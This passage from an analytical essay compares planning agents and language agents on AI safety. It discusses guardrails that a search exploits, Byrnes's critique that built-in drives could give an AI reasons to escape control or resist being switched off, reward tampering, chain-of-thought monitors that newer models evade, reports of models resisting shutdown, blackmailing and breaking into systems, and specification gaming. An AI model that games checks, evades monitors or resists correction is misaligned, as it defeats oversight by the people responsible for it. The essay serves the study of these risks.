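
A guardrail that is nearly always right may still fail often, because the planner searches many plans for the best one the guardrail approves. Suppose the learned guardrail mistakes an unsafe shortcut for a safe one once in 10,000 times, and its mistakes are independent. If the planner considers one unsafe shortcut, the chance that the guardrail approves it is 0.01%. If the planner considers 1,000, the chance that at least one is approved is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. The planner will then choose one of the approved shortcuts, because they are faster than the detour.

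More computation therefore makes the planner better both at its task and at finding the guardrail's mistakes. LeCun prefers differentiable world models, which let a planner calculate how to adjust each action to better meet its objective instead of trying actions one by one. Researchers use the same kind of calculation to find tiny changes to a picture that make an image classifier mislabel it.

The world model's errors grow as the robot plans further ahead. If the robot's estimate of someone's position is off by 1 cm and the error grows by 10% per step, the estimate will be off by about 1.2 metres after 50 steps. LeCun made a similar argument against language models, that their errors accumulate. He accepts that detailed predictions get harder over longer periods, and would use more abstract predictions for those. The robot can also replan at every step, so it can stop if the person moves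 unexpectedly.

LeCun also suggests representing several plausible futures and planning for the worst of them. If the person steps into the robot's path in 3 out of 100 predicted futures, the average guardrail cost might be acceptable, but a planner that considers the worst case will slow down. This protects only against futures that the world model can predict. Over a long enough period, nearly every plan has some terrible possible outcome, and a planner that avoided all of them would do almost nothing. Such caution also conflicts with LeCun's account of curiosity. He told Manyika that a system should try actions whose outcomes it can't predict, as babies do when they throw toys out of a highchair to see whether they fall.

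These problems look manageable for a robot that moves slowly and replans often. Writing a guardrail against a takeover is much harder. The guardrail would have to represent whether people had granted the system its power and could still take it back. That depends on laws, intentions and events that may be years away, and LeCun expects the world model to predict the fewest details that far ahead. Replanning wouldn't help much if the system noticed its mistake only after people had lost the ability to correct it.

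### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees with LeCun about much of how a future AI might work, but in 2023 he wrote a detailed critique of the motives LeCun proposed giving it. LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that measures the system's discomfort. In a robot, the cost would be high when it was in danger or holding dangerous tools, and low when its battery was full, when it encountered something new or when it noticed that people nearby were happy. LeCun compared these drives to hunger, pain, curiosity and empathy.

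Byrnes argues that the first three drives would give the AI reasons to escape human control. An AI that wants a full battery could worry that people won't recharge it, and one that wants new experiences could worry that its owners will bore it. Controlling its own situation would solve either problem. He thinks removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because the AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive. Treating the AI kindly wouldn't be enough either, because a sociopath who is treated well may cooperate only as long as cooperating is useful.

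The empathy drive is supposed to counteract this. LeCun gave no method for building it, so Byrnes guessed at one. People would watch video from the robot's camera and score each frame on questions such as "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" and "Is a human praising me right now?" Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

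Such a network might give a nearly perfect score to a room full of people strapped to beds, on permanent heroin drips, who keep thanking the AI for the heroin. Byrnes sees no strong reason to expect that the AI wouldn't arrange this. He doesn't claim that it certainly would, because people can know that heroin feels good without wanting to take it.

He also gives a less gruesome example. An AI watches films of happy people because they lower its cost, so it starts making its own. While editing one, it finds that certain strange textures lower the cost much further, and it now aims to watch them on a loop. The textures have this effect because of an error in one of the AI's own networks. This could become dangerous if somebody tries to turn the film off, because the AI would have a reason to stop them.

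The frozen network might misjudge scenes unlike the ones people scored, and the trainable critic, which estimates future costs, might misjudge plans unlike anything the AI has tried. An AI that can invent new technology will consider many such plans. If the critic rates one of them far too highly, the AI has no way to tell it from a brilliant plan.

Byrnes's critique is weaker against a guardrail that only sets a limit. A robot that must stay a metre away from people gains nothing by drugging them. But limits don't give a system a reason to care about people, and a planner with a demanding task can still benefit from harmful plans the limits don't exclude. LeCun could reply that the laws people live under have loopholes too, but most people are also restrained by social instincts, which limits alone don't give a planner.

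LeCun doesn't seem to have answered the critique in detail. In his April 2026 slides for AMI Labs, the company where he now works on this architecture, he promises "controllable and safe" systems and includes guardrail costs in the diagrams, but gives no method for specifying them. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to the architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections. One commenter on the critique proposed making the world model learn slowly enough for people and safety mechanisms to keep up, perhaps changing little in any five-year period. That could work, but a company whose competitors update their systems every few months might not accept it.

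Another reader noted that GPT-4 seemed to have learned some moral reasoning from people, which might provide the missing cost function. Byrnes answered that he knew of no method for turning internet text into anything like a human's innate drives. He guesses that writing down those drives would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but says nobody knows what the lines are. Engineers could instead ask a language model to judge each plan. The planner's safety would then depend on the kind of system LeCun considers unsafe, and the planner would be searching for plans that fool it.

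### Judging the future by today's reward

An explicit planner allows one remedy that would be hard to apply to a system without a planner. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each step with a clean floor, but can also edit its reward function to give 100 per step whatever the state of the floor. Over ten steps, a planner that maximises the reward it will receive predicts a total of 10 from cleaning and 1,000 from editing the function, so it edits the function.

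The remedy is to judge every imagined future with the reward function that the robot has now:

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \gamma^k R_k(s_k)}_{\text{reward the robot will receive}} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \underbrace{\sum_k \gamma^k R_0(s_k)}_{\text{futures judged by today's function}}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward function in place at step $k$, and $R_0$ is the present one. The robot predicts that after the edit it would stop cleaning and the floor would get dirty. That future is worth 0 under $R_0$, while cleaning is worth 10, so the robot has no reason to make the edit. A loving parent has a similar reason to refuse a pill that would make them happy to abandon their children.

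This remedy works only if the planner can apply a known reward function to imagined states. A language model trained by RLVR does not do this, so training can reinforce an attempt that changes the checker. LeCun's design is much closer to the remedy because it applies fixed cost functions to predicted states.

However, a planner with an incentive to protect its present reward function also has a reason to resist correction. Suppose the robot's owners decide that it should work in the garden instead. Its present function gives no reward for gardening, so the robot can expect a reward of up to 10 if it blocks the update and none if it allows it. Everitt and colleagues also consider a robot that plans as if it would always follow its present function, even if someone changed it. This robot ignores how an update would affect its later behaviour, so it has no reason to cause or prevent one. But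 it can also plan badly as a result. For example, it might take the furniture out of a room before cleaning it, although its owners are about to send it to the garden permanently.

The robot could also leave its reward function unchanged and alter the function's input, for example by covering its camera with a picture of a clean floor. Everitt and colleagues propose basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of directly on its observations. The robot would still believe that the floor behind the picture is dirty, so covering the camera would not increase its reward. But the reward function must then identify which of the world model's variables represent a dirty floor, and LeCun's guardrails face the same problem.

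Cohen's argument about the box and the camera concerns an agent that must infer where its reward comes from. The argument does not apply to present-reward planning to the extent that designers can specify the reward function in advance. Even then, present-reward planning removes only the incentive to tamper with that function. A robot with a badly chosen goal, or with a good goal and a long planning horizon, could still have an incentive to disable its off switch.

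### Guardrails in simulated robots

Researchers have measured how well guardrails constrain planners in simulation. SafeDreamer, a 2023 system by Weidong Huang and colleagues, adds safety costs to Dreamer, the agent that learns from futures predicted by its world model. They tested it in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots try to reach goals without entering hazardous areas or hitting objects. The simulator assigns a cost whenever a robot acts unsafely, and the world model learns to predict that cost along with the reward.

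Before it acts, one version of SafeDreamer simulates many sequences of actions and estimates the reward and cost of each. If enough of them stay within the cost limit, it favours the safe ones with the highest reward. If too few do, it favours the ones with the lowest cost. Other versions multiply the cost by a weight that rises when the robot exceeds the cost limit and falls when it doesn't, so nobody has to set the weight by hand.

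SafeDreamer kept safety violations close to zero on a variety of tasks, including some where the robot had only camera images as input. This is good evidence that a planner can learn to follow a safety constraint it can measure. Safety-Gymnasium makes measurement unusually easy, because the simulator has the position of every hazard and records each violation correctly. SafeDreamer also learned what was unsafe by doing unsafe things in training. That is harmless in a simulator, but an agent can't learn to avoid takeovers by attempting them. A violation rate close to zero is also excellent for collisions, but not for events that people can't undo.

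Demonstrations of LeCun's own approach have so far provided less evidence about safety. V-JEPA 2-AC, a planner that he and colleagues at Meta announced in June 2025, learned from less than 62 hours of robot video and then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked up and placed objects by planning towards an image of the desired result. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the demonstrations tested task completion and did not test whether a guardrail could stop the planner.

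### Keeping the world model and dropping the goals

Bengio wants to keep the learned model of the world and remove the part that pursues goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its world model would produce theories to explain its data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Scientist AI would treat text as evidence to explain rather than as something to imitate. If many people wrote that a drug was safe, it would assess whether they were right, mistaken or trying to sell it.

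It would answer a question $x$ by averaging over theories instead of trusting a single one:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(y \mid x, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid D)$$

Each theory $\tau$ assigns a probability to the answer $y$, and is weighted by its plausibility given the data $D$. Suppose the question is whether a proposed action will cause serious harm. One theory has a plausibility of 95% and puts the chance of harm at 0.1%. Another has a plausibility of 5% and puts it at 40%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action. If the system used only the most plausible theory, the guardrail would allow it.

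*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, studies a more cautious rule, which relies on the most worrying theory that is still plausible. In the example, that theory gives a 40% chance of harm. The paper uses such theories to derive bounds on the true risk, provided the true theory is among those the system considers. The question still has to define harm, but people can state the definition in words and ask about harm in several ways. LeCun's guardrail, by contrast, has to be a cost function over the world model's states.

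Bengio argues that Scientist AI would be safe because a question has a correct probability given the data, and training rewards the system only for getting close to it. The system isn't supposed to prefer one future to another, so it has no use for power. This resembles the argument that a pure text predictor has no reason to take over, and it has some of the same gaps. A prediction can also affect what it predicts, as when a forecast that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank, so the system would need to answer as if nobody were going to act on its answers.

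One objection is that people will turn Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could write a short program that lists 1,000 possible actions, asks Scientist AI which is most likely to make the user rich, carries out that action and repeats the process. This program would be a planning agent with Scientist AI as its world model. Its search would favor actions whose benefits Scientist AI overestimated, and it would have the same incentives as any other planner with that goal. Nothing in Scientist AI's training prevents this, so access to it would need controls.

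Bengio accepted the point in an interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin. He said he had focused too much on safe predictors that only answer questions, when people were demanding and building agents with goals. In the short term, he would use a non-agentic predictor to improve the monitors that companies already put around agents they don't trust. The agent would propose an action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm, and the monitor would block the action if that chance was too high. This check on each action could work with a language agent as well as a planning agent, so it isn't an advantage unique to LeCun's architecture.

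The monitored agent might still find harmful actions that the predictor rates as safe. If it couldn't run the predictor privately, this would be harder for it than for a planner with a built-in guardrail, because each attempt would risk detection. Developers could lose this advantage by training the agent to get past the monitor, for example by rewarding it whenever the monitor approves its plan.

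The 2025 proposal is a research plan and reports no trained Scientist AI. That June, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to build one, with about $30 million in initial funding. He said at the time that the guardrail would need to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero will therefore have to keep up with much richer companies or persuade one of them to build the predictor.

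## Whose reasoning can people read and correct?

A language agent keeps its goal, notes and plans as ordinary sentences, so people can read and edit them. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that this makes losing control of a future general AI much less likely than with other designs, such as agents trained by reinforcement learning.

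Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, in which every resident is a language agent. The program records what each resident sees, uses GPT-3.5 to select the memories that matter, and then prompts it with those memories to write a plan. One resident, Sam Moore, starts the day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it asking people to vote for him. Anyone can open his file and read why he is talking to everybody.

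### Goals written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first claim that language agents avoid reward misspecification, their name for the problem behind specification gaming. In 2017, Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. A designer could instead tell a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and the agent's language model can already distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

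This works for the instruction, but developers also use rewards to train the model that reads it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention an agent trained on human ratings to grasp a ball that instead learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera. They also cite evidence that language models trained on ratings adjust their answers to suit the user. A clearly written goal doesn't remove habits like these, and RLVR has since given models many more chances to learn them.

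Their second claim is about goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in places with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop once it has enough. Another of Langosco's agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line and, when it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, tended to choose the gem. It couldn't have learned from its training whether colour or shape mattered, but people can tell a language agent which one they meant.

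They can do so only if they notice the ambiguity. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that is mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, when it discovers that the mining is harming an intelligent form of life. They admit a real danger that the agent would keep mining, though they think a person might too. They expect it would at least leave a readable account of its reasons. That would help a later inquiry, but nobody could read it in time to stop the mining.

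The third claim is that people can interpret language agents. The network that writes the plan is still opaque, but so are human neurons, and we usually explain what people do by their beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with AlphaGo, a Go program that played a move in 2016 so unlike human play that commentators took it for a mistake. The move proved pivotal in winning the game. An AI that took unfamiliar routes to power would be similarly hard to predict. A weaker AI could check each of a language agent's plans and block the dangerous ones, provided the written plan drives the agent's actions.

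### Is the risk ten times lower?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate that language agents cut the risk roughly tenfold. They start from four probabilities in Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, all of which assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and give two examples of how far language agents might lower them.

| Step, assuming the steps above it | Carlsmith | Large cuts | Small cuts |
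|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder to build than AGI that doesn't | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 9.9% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

With the large cuts, for example, the total is

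$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

That is a 200-fold reduction, and the small cuts give about a fivefold reduction. Neither calculation produces a tenfold reduction.

The large cuts also seem to count the same advantage more than once. The third step assumes that the first two have happened, so safe agents turned out to be hard to build even with goals written in English. In that case, the agents' written plans would probably be less trustworthy too, and there is less reason to expect people to catch a takeover by reading them. Cutting only the first probability to a tenth brings the total to 1%, a tenfold reduction. The headline figure is therefore possible, but it depends on a guess about how much easier alignment becomes.

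The overall risk also depends on what companies build. Even if language agents carried no risk and every other design kept the full 10%, a tenfold fall to 1% would require a 90% chance that AGI would be a language agent. At 70%, the risk would fall to 3%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their estimates take deployment into account, and they expect language agents to win because they are capable, easy to use and easy to understand.

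### The model behind the text

One worry is that the underlying language model might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model isn't told its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights also don't change while the agent runs, so to pursue a long plan of its own, it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them.

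This description was reasonable for a program wrapped around GPT-4 in 2023. It is much less accurate now because developers train models to use tools and operate computers, and a model trained on thousands of such tasks has plenty of information about its role. Fixed weights are still an advantage where developers keep them that way.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest further precautions. Developers could stop improving the model at about GPT-4's level and instead make agents more useful by giving them longer memories and better tools. They could have GPT-4 grade a stronger model's plans for danger. Or they could let the agent act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan, although copies of one network are likely to share its faults.

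The first precaution would put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals ignored it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that language agents may do badly at tasks that need practical skill or experimentation, and that this would push investment towards reinforcement learning. They propose keeping the readable plan at the top and using reinforcement learning for narrow skills beneath it. But developers have used reinforcement learning to train the language model that writes the plans, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wanted to avoid.

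### Obedient agents and bad actors

If an agent is easy to direct, terrorists can easily direct it too. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, argues that this makes language agents more likely to do harm than good. Some of the harm, such as the release of an engineered disease, might be irreversible. Criminals don't have to wait for regulatory approval, as a company with a new cancer test does. Yum doubts that limiting access would work for long, since software leaks, hackers steal it, and users regularly get around the refusals that developers train into models.

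Yum adds that readable reasoning can encourage misuse. An organisation might hesitate to have an AI design a weapon if it couldn't tell what the AI was planning, but might feel safe enough to go ahead if it could read the plans.

Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum doesn't compare language agents with what would happen without them. Yum lists AI surveillance as a bad outcome and AI cancer screening as a good one, but both depend mostly on progress in computer vision and basic language models, so they would arrive even without language agents. Yum's list also leaves out the catastrophe that language agents are supposed to prevent. Yum says that misaligned AI is often harmless, but his examples include a mistranslated name and a virtual assistant that gave unhelpful answers about cheese. Kirk-Giannini points out that people worried about misalignment have much more capable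 systems in mind.

Suppose that without language agents the risk from misalignment were 10% and the risk from misuse 2%. If language agents cut the misalignment risk to 1%, they would increase the total risk only by raising the misuse risk above 11%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Yum would need an argument of this form and doesn't give one. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider both risks severe and see a tension between reducing one and reducing the other, but they argue that in principle some ways of aligning AI need not make misuse worse.

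Most of the misuse Yum describes isn't an AI takeover. If a general used obedient AI agents to seize a country and could still switch them off, the general, not the AI, would have taken over. The distinction would matter less if he gave the agents so much power that he couldn't later take it back.

### Does written reasoning show what the model is doing?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They found that a hint in the question, such as the user saying which answer they favoured, could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and that the models would then argue for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried by this, partly because they couldn't reproduce the result with GPT-4.

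In later models, too, a chain of thought can leave out something that decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models questions with hints and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

It may still be hard for a language model to keep a complicated plan out of its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several rival companies and many other organisations, gives a reason based on the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes information upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result can get from the top back to the bottom only if the model writes it down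 as a token and reads it again. A network with 100 layers could do at most about 100 steps in a row before writing something, so a plan that needed 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, would have to pass through the text several times.

Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. Using a hint takes very few steps, so the results of Chen and colleagues don't contradict it. Models also often think out loud when they don't need to, and some have openly written that they were about to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

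A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may still miss the important part. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text might contain only the innocent steps, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning. The second problem should get worse as people trust AI with more control. An agent that already runs a power grid might need only one command to do harm, rather than the long plan it would need to break in.

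"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warns that people could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. Pretraining on human text gives models a habit of reasoning in ordinary language, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only the result, so enough of it might make the reasoning unreadable. Training the chain of thought to look good might make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning, and a new architecture might let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The paper asks developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version if monitoring gets harder during training.

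Researchers have begun to develop such measures. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to grade whether the reasoning is understandable and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a broader set of tests and a single score for comparing models.

### GPT-6 Astra

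In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It evaded the monitors in some tests where researchers told it to. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the argument that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

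OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The flag counts are a fair comparison only if the monitor caught the same share of misbehaviour in both models. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 cases with Sol but 40 with Astra, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI has other evidence of better behaviour, including separate alignment tests, so the improvement may well be real. But a low number of flags becomes less reassuring as monitoring gets weaker, and OpenAI says it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

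One possible cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run each token through the same layers more than once. A 100-layer network that looped four times could do about 400 steps in a row before writing anything. The safety researchers Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. According to TNW (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused and said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". He and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the critics, both signed the 2025 position paper.

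Cost may also push companies toward models whose reasoning is harder to read. Inc. Russia describes OpenAI research on models from GPT-5 to Astra, which links the decline in readability to greater ability, architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. A company answering millions of requests would pay that extra cost on each one. The same research found that models with more control over their chain of thought weren't always better at evading monitors, so such control isn't proof of deception.

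The decline seems to have continued after GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's third claim was probably truer of the language agents of 2023 than of today's.

### Reading a planning agent

When a planning agent uses an explicit search, engineers can log every sequence of actions it considered and the reward it predicted for each. In the off-switch example, the log would show that the agent compared leaving the switch alone, worth 9.2, with disabling it, worth 98. This record is more reliable than a chain of thought because the logged comparison determined the action. But it is hard to understand what the agent predicted would happen.

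MuZero's moves are easy to read, but the positions it predicts are lists of numbers that need not resemble a board. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating strategies unlike those MuZero had followed in training. MuZero can still plan because its policy network keeps the search close to familiar moves. But the model is least reliable when people use it to check very unusual plans, which would presumably include an attempt to seize power.

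Dreamer is easier to inspect because its world model learns partly by reconstructing what the agent sees, so engineers can turn its predictions into images. Hafner and colleagues gave the model five frames of video and a list of future actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames. People could use such images to see what a robot's model predicts before the robot moves.

But predicted images leave out a lot. An image of a completed bank transfer doesn't show whether the account owner agreed to it. Dreamer's actor also doesn't search when it acts, so the images show what is likely to follow an action but not why the actor chose it. LeCun's preferred world models make abstract predictions, so they wouldn't provide images unless someone trained another network to translate those predictions.

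A planner's log shows what drove its choice, but people struggle to read it. A language agent's text is easy to read but may not show what drove the agent's choice. A system that combines the two could have either problem.

### Plans that nobody wrote down

Both kinds of system can also plan inside the network, without producing a log or a written plan. Researchers have found such internal plans in a few cases.

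Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, running without its usual search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network's internal activity contained information about moves it hadn't made yet. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe (a small model trained to extract one kind of information from a network's activity) identified the best move two turns ahead 92% of the time. Disturbing the activity on the square of that future move worsened the network's choice of current move much more than disturbing other squares did.

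In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent had no separate world model and no built-in search. Using probes, they read from its network which squares it expected to step onto and where it expected to push each box. The plan developed over several rounds of internal computation, and extra time to think helped the agent solve more puzzles. When the researchers changed the plan inside the network, the agent often followed the new one, which is strong evidence that the plan affected its behaviour.

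A language model does something similar when it writes rhymes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in 2025, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" internally, though someone reading the text would have seen no sign of either word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

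These plans are tiny compared with a plan to take over a company's computers, and the researchers knew roughly what to look for. A Sokoban board has a fixed number of squares and boxes, so researchers can build a probe for each direction of movement. Nobody has a similar list of the ways an AI could gain power. But the methods work on both planning agents and language models, and they don't depend on the system writing honestly. They may be the best way to oversee language models if written reasoning becomes less useful.

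### Correcting a system that is already in use

People can correct a language agent's goal by rewriting a sentence. If it keeps buying non-refundable tickets, its owner can tell it to stop, and the instruction applies from the next step. Problems in the underlying model take longer to fix, because developers have to retrain it or go back to an older version. A company that runs the model on its own computers can then replace it for all its users at once, but it can't replace copies people have already downloaded.

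Companies are also building faster ways to intervene. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI told two members of the US Congress it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities" for its models. Automated shutdown depends on detecting in time that a model needs to be stopped, and Bensinger quotes Pachocki saying that understanding what models can do gets harder as they become more capable.

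A planner that searches at every step is, in one respect, even easier to correct, because engineers can replace its cost function and its next plan will pursue the new goal. Dreamer is slower to change, since its actor learned its behaviour from the old reward and has to train on the new one. A long planning horizon is a more serious obstacle for both, because the planner may predict the correction and have a reason to prevent it, as with the robot whose owners wanted to move it to the garden. A language agent that pursues a goal persistently enough can have the same reason, but a model that has learned mostly from human text may also accept a correction because people in its position usually would.

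Correction gets harder if the system keeps learning. Suppose a warehouse robot updates its network every night and, six months later, engineers notice that it has started to ignore people's instructions. They could restore the copy they tested in January, but the robot would lose everything useful it had learned since. To choose a more recent copy, they would need to know when the problem began. The restored robot might also learn the same bad habit again. If 1,000 robots were learning separately, the engineers would have to check each robot's history.

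A language agent with fixed weights learns by adding notes to its memory, and people can delete a bad note without touching the rest. But there may be too many notes for people to read. An agent that writes 2,000 words an hour produces about 17.5 million words a year, so another AI would have to do most of the checking. The advantage also lasts only while the weights stay fixed. Byrnes thinks that language models would have to keep updating their weights to get far beyond human knowledge. If developers let deployed models do that, a language agent would be about as hard to correct as the warehouse robot.

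## What have the two kinds of system done so far?

Language models have resisted shutdown in tests, threatened a fictional supervisor with blackmail and, in 2026, broken into the computers of real organisations. There seem to be no comparable reports about planning agents, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, because most of them have only played games or moved robot arms. People often cite older experiments on agents trained by reward in place of the missing evidence, but most of those agents had no world model.

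### Boats, bricks and fireballs

The agent that flipped a Lego brick over instead of stacking it is one of many that earned reward without doing the intended task. In a 2016 example from the OpenAI researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, an agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and circled there hitting them. It never finished the race, but it outscored human players. Training had pushed both agents' networks towards actions that brought reward, and neither agent used a learned model to plan ahead.

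*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a more relevant case, because its agent cheated inside a learned model. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, where the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot across a room. They trained a world model on these recordings to predict what the player would see next and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model and scored it by how many steps it survived, up to 2,100.

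In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These moves don't work in the real game. The researchers made the model harder to exploit by using a setting called temperature to add randomness to its predictions.

| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
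|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player who moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At 0.10, the agent didn't need to exploit the model, because the model's monsters never shot, whatever the agent did. At 1.15, the agent had a much harder time finding tricks that worked, and it did better in the real game than in the model.

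This agent used its world model roughly as Dreamer does, learning from imagined futures and then acting without a search. It's a fair example of a planning agent going wrong, but not of a dangerous one, because an agent that relies on fireballs vanishing gets hit when they don't. A planner with a badly wrong world model will usually fail at whatever it attempts, probably including a takeover.

Better world models should reduce that kind of failure. A more accurate model would have stopped the Doom agent from counting on harmless fireballs. But better models can make another kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a planner whose learned reward model is biased. If its predictions about the world improve, it plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a planning version of the boat agent would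 have found its lagoon sooner with a more accurate world model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows in theory that the Doom problem is hard to avoid. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect. The paper calls a world model exploitable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

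If the agent's policy may change over time in any way, a world model either ranks all policies exactly as reality does or gets some pair backwards, except when every policy does equally well in the model or the environment. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which a relaxed version of the problem can't arise.

The result gives a second reason to prefer short horizons, besides the one from the off-switch example. But it doesn't show that a planner will find the pair it misranks, or that the mistake will matter.

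### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

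An agent that just runs right will bump into the coin fairly often, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at dodging hazards.

Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues at DeepMind replicated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. Developers can apply this fix only if they know which two goals the training data fail to separate. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had created the ambiguity on purpose.

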